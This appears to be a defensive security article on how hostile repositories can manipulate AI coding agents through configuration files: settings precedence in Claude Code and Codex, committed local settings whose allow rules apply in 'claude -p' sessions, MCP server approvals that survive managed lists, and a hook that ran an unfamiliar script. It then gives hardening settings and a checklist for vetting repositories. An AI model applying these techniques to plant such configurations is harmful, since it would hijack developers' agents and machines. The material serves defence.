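When Claude Code settings conflict, the employer's managed settings take precedence, followed by command-line settings, the developer's local file for the project, the project's shared file and the developer's own user settings, according to Claude Code's documentation.

Project settings override user settings so that a team can choose one setup for everyone. A cautious developer therefore can't rely on their user settings. If they set `disableAllHooks` to true there, a hostile project can set it back to false. Passing the setting on the command line works, because command-line settings override project settings, but the developer has to remember to do this every time.

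Claude Code handles lists differently, usually combining them across configuration files, so each file can add entries but can't remove another file's. A rule that forbids an action still overrides any rule that allows it.

Codex ranks the levels differently. Command-line settings take priority, followed by the user's chosen profile, the trusted project's configuration, the user's configuration and the system file `/etc/codex/config.toml`. A trusted project can therefore override settings that an employer puts in the system file. Administrators can enforce rules through a separate file, `requirements.toml`, for example to make Codex ignore all hooks except their own.

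Claude Code's local settings file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, is meant to be private. When Claude Code first writes the file, it configures git to ignore it in all of the developer's repositories. But that exclusion applies only on the developer's machine, so an attacker can still commit a file with the same name, and a victim who clones the repository receives it. If git tracks the file, or if `.claude` is a symbolic link, Claude Code treats the file as part of the repository and does not apply its allow rules until the user trusts the folder.

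An archive can deliver the same file without git tracking it. An interactive session still does not apply the file's allow rules until the user trusts the folder, but a `claude -p` session counts as trusted for this purpose and applies them. Someone who unpacks a stranger's project and runs `claude -p` in it may therefore give the model permissions that the stranger chose.

### A managed setting that overrides the project

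Suppose a hostile project defines an MCP server called "linter" and has this `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "enableAllProjectMcpServers": true,
  "enabledMcpjsonServers": ["linter"],
  "disableAllHooks": false,
  "permissions": { "allow": ["Bash(npm test)"] }
}
```

The employer has installed the following file on the developer's computer. On Linux it belongs at `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json`.

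```json
{
  "enableAllProjectMcpServers": false,
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [],
  "disableAllHooks": true,
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "permissions": { "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable" }
}
```

The developer trusts the folder, and Claude Code combines the two files.

| Setting | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `enableAllProjectMcpServers` | False | It has a single value, so the managed one wins |
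| `enabledMcpjsonServers` | "linter" is still approved | It is a list, and the managed file can't remove entries |
| `allowedMcpServers` | "linter" should not load | Only the employer's list counts, and "linter" isn't on it |
| `disableAllHooks` | True | The managed value wins |
| `permissions.allow` | The rule for `npm test` has no effect | Only the employer's permission rules count |

The second row shows a problem with Adversa's advice. Adversa recommends managed settings that turn off `enableAllProjectMcpServers` and set `enabledMcpjsonServers` to an empty list, and says this neutralises the whole attack on that machine. But if Claude Code combines this list as it does most others, an empty managed list removes nothing, and the project's approval of "linter" still applies. The employer needs both the lock, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, and a list of allowed servers. Anthropic warns that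 with the lock but no list, every server loads unless a rule explicitly denies it.

This configuration has drawbacks. `disableAllHooks` also turns off the employer's own hooks, including any that check commands for safety. Teams that use MCP servers have to get them added to the list. The file also doesn't block the project's environment variables, so an attack through `PATH` could still work. The employer can fix the values of individual variables in managed settings, but would have to name each one.

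An administrator should run `/status` on one machine to confirm that Claude Code has loaded the file. By default, Claude Code uses only one source of managed settings for most keys, so it would largely ignore this file if the employer also sent settings from Anthropic's web console. If the file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code won't start. But if the developer's account doesn't have permission to read the file and there is no other managed source, sessions start without the policy.

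Even when managed settings load correctly, a developer with administrator rights can edit the settings file. The settings also don't apply to Anthropic's cloud sessions or to Codex, Cursor or any other agent.

### Steps for an unfamiliar repository

1. Ask for an address to clone instead of an archive. If only an archive exists, don't unpack it on your main machine, where a shell prompt or editor might run git in it.
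2. Create a disposable environment without your home folder, login keys or work accounts. Don't build it from the project's own container settings.
3. Clone or unpack the project there, and read the configuration in a plain text viewer before starting an editor or agent. Check `.claude`, `.mcp.json`, `.codex`, `.gemini`, `.cursor`, `.vscode`, `.devcontainer` and the scripts in `package.json`. For an archive, check `.git/config` and `.git/hooks` too.
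4. Follow every reference to another file, and look for hidden bare repositories and programs with familiar names such as `git`.
5. Start the agent without the project's configuration if it has an option for this, such as Claude Code's `--setting-sources user`. Use a separate API key with a low spending limit, and keep approval prompts on.
6. Trust the folder only inside the disposable environment, and only if the work requires it.
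7. Copy out only the changes you need, as text you have read. Then delete the environment and revoke its key.
8. If you keep using the project, check what each pull changes in the configuration folders before you open it again.

Reading a repository's configuration files before starting the agent takes little effort and catches careless attackers. Anyone who looked in mantine-datatable's `.claude/settings.json` after the Miasma commit could have seen a hook that started an unfamiliar script. Datadog Security Labs has published a search that checks the usual configuration folders for 21 suspicious terms, such as `hooks`, `command`, `PATH` and `folderOpen`.

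A search with no results doesn't prove that the project is safe. The meaning of a file depends on the program that reads it, and a reviewer can't know every program that the agent, the editor and the build tools will start. Some of the code may not be in the repository at all, because a package manager or script downloads it later, and the server can send the reviewer something different from what it sends the victim. The check also covers only the version that the reviewer read. A reviewer who finds something suspicious has good reason to reject the project, but one who finds nothing still has good reason to use the disposable environment.
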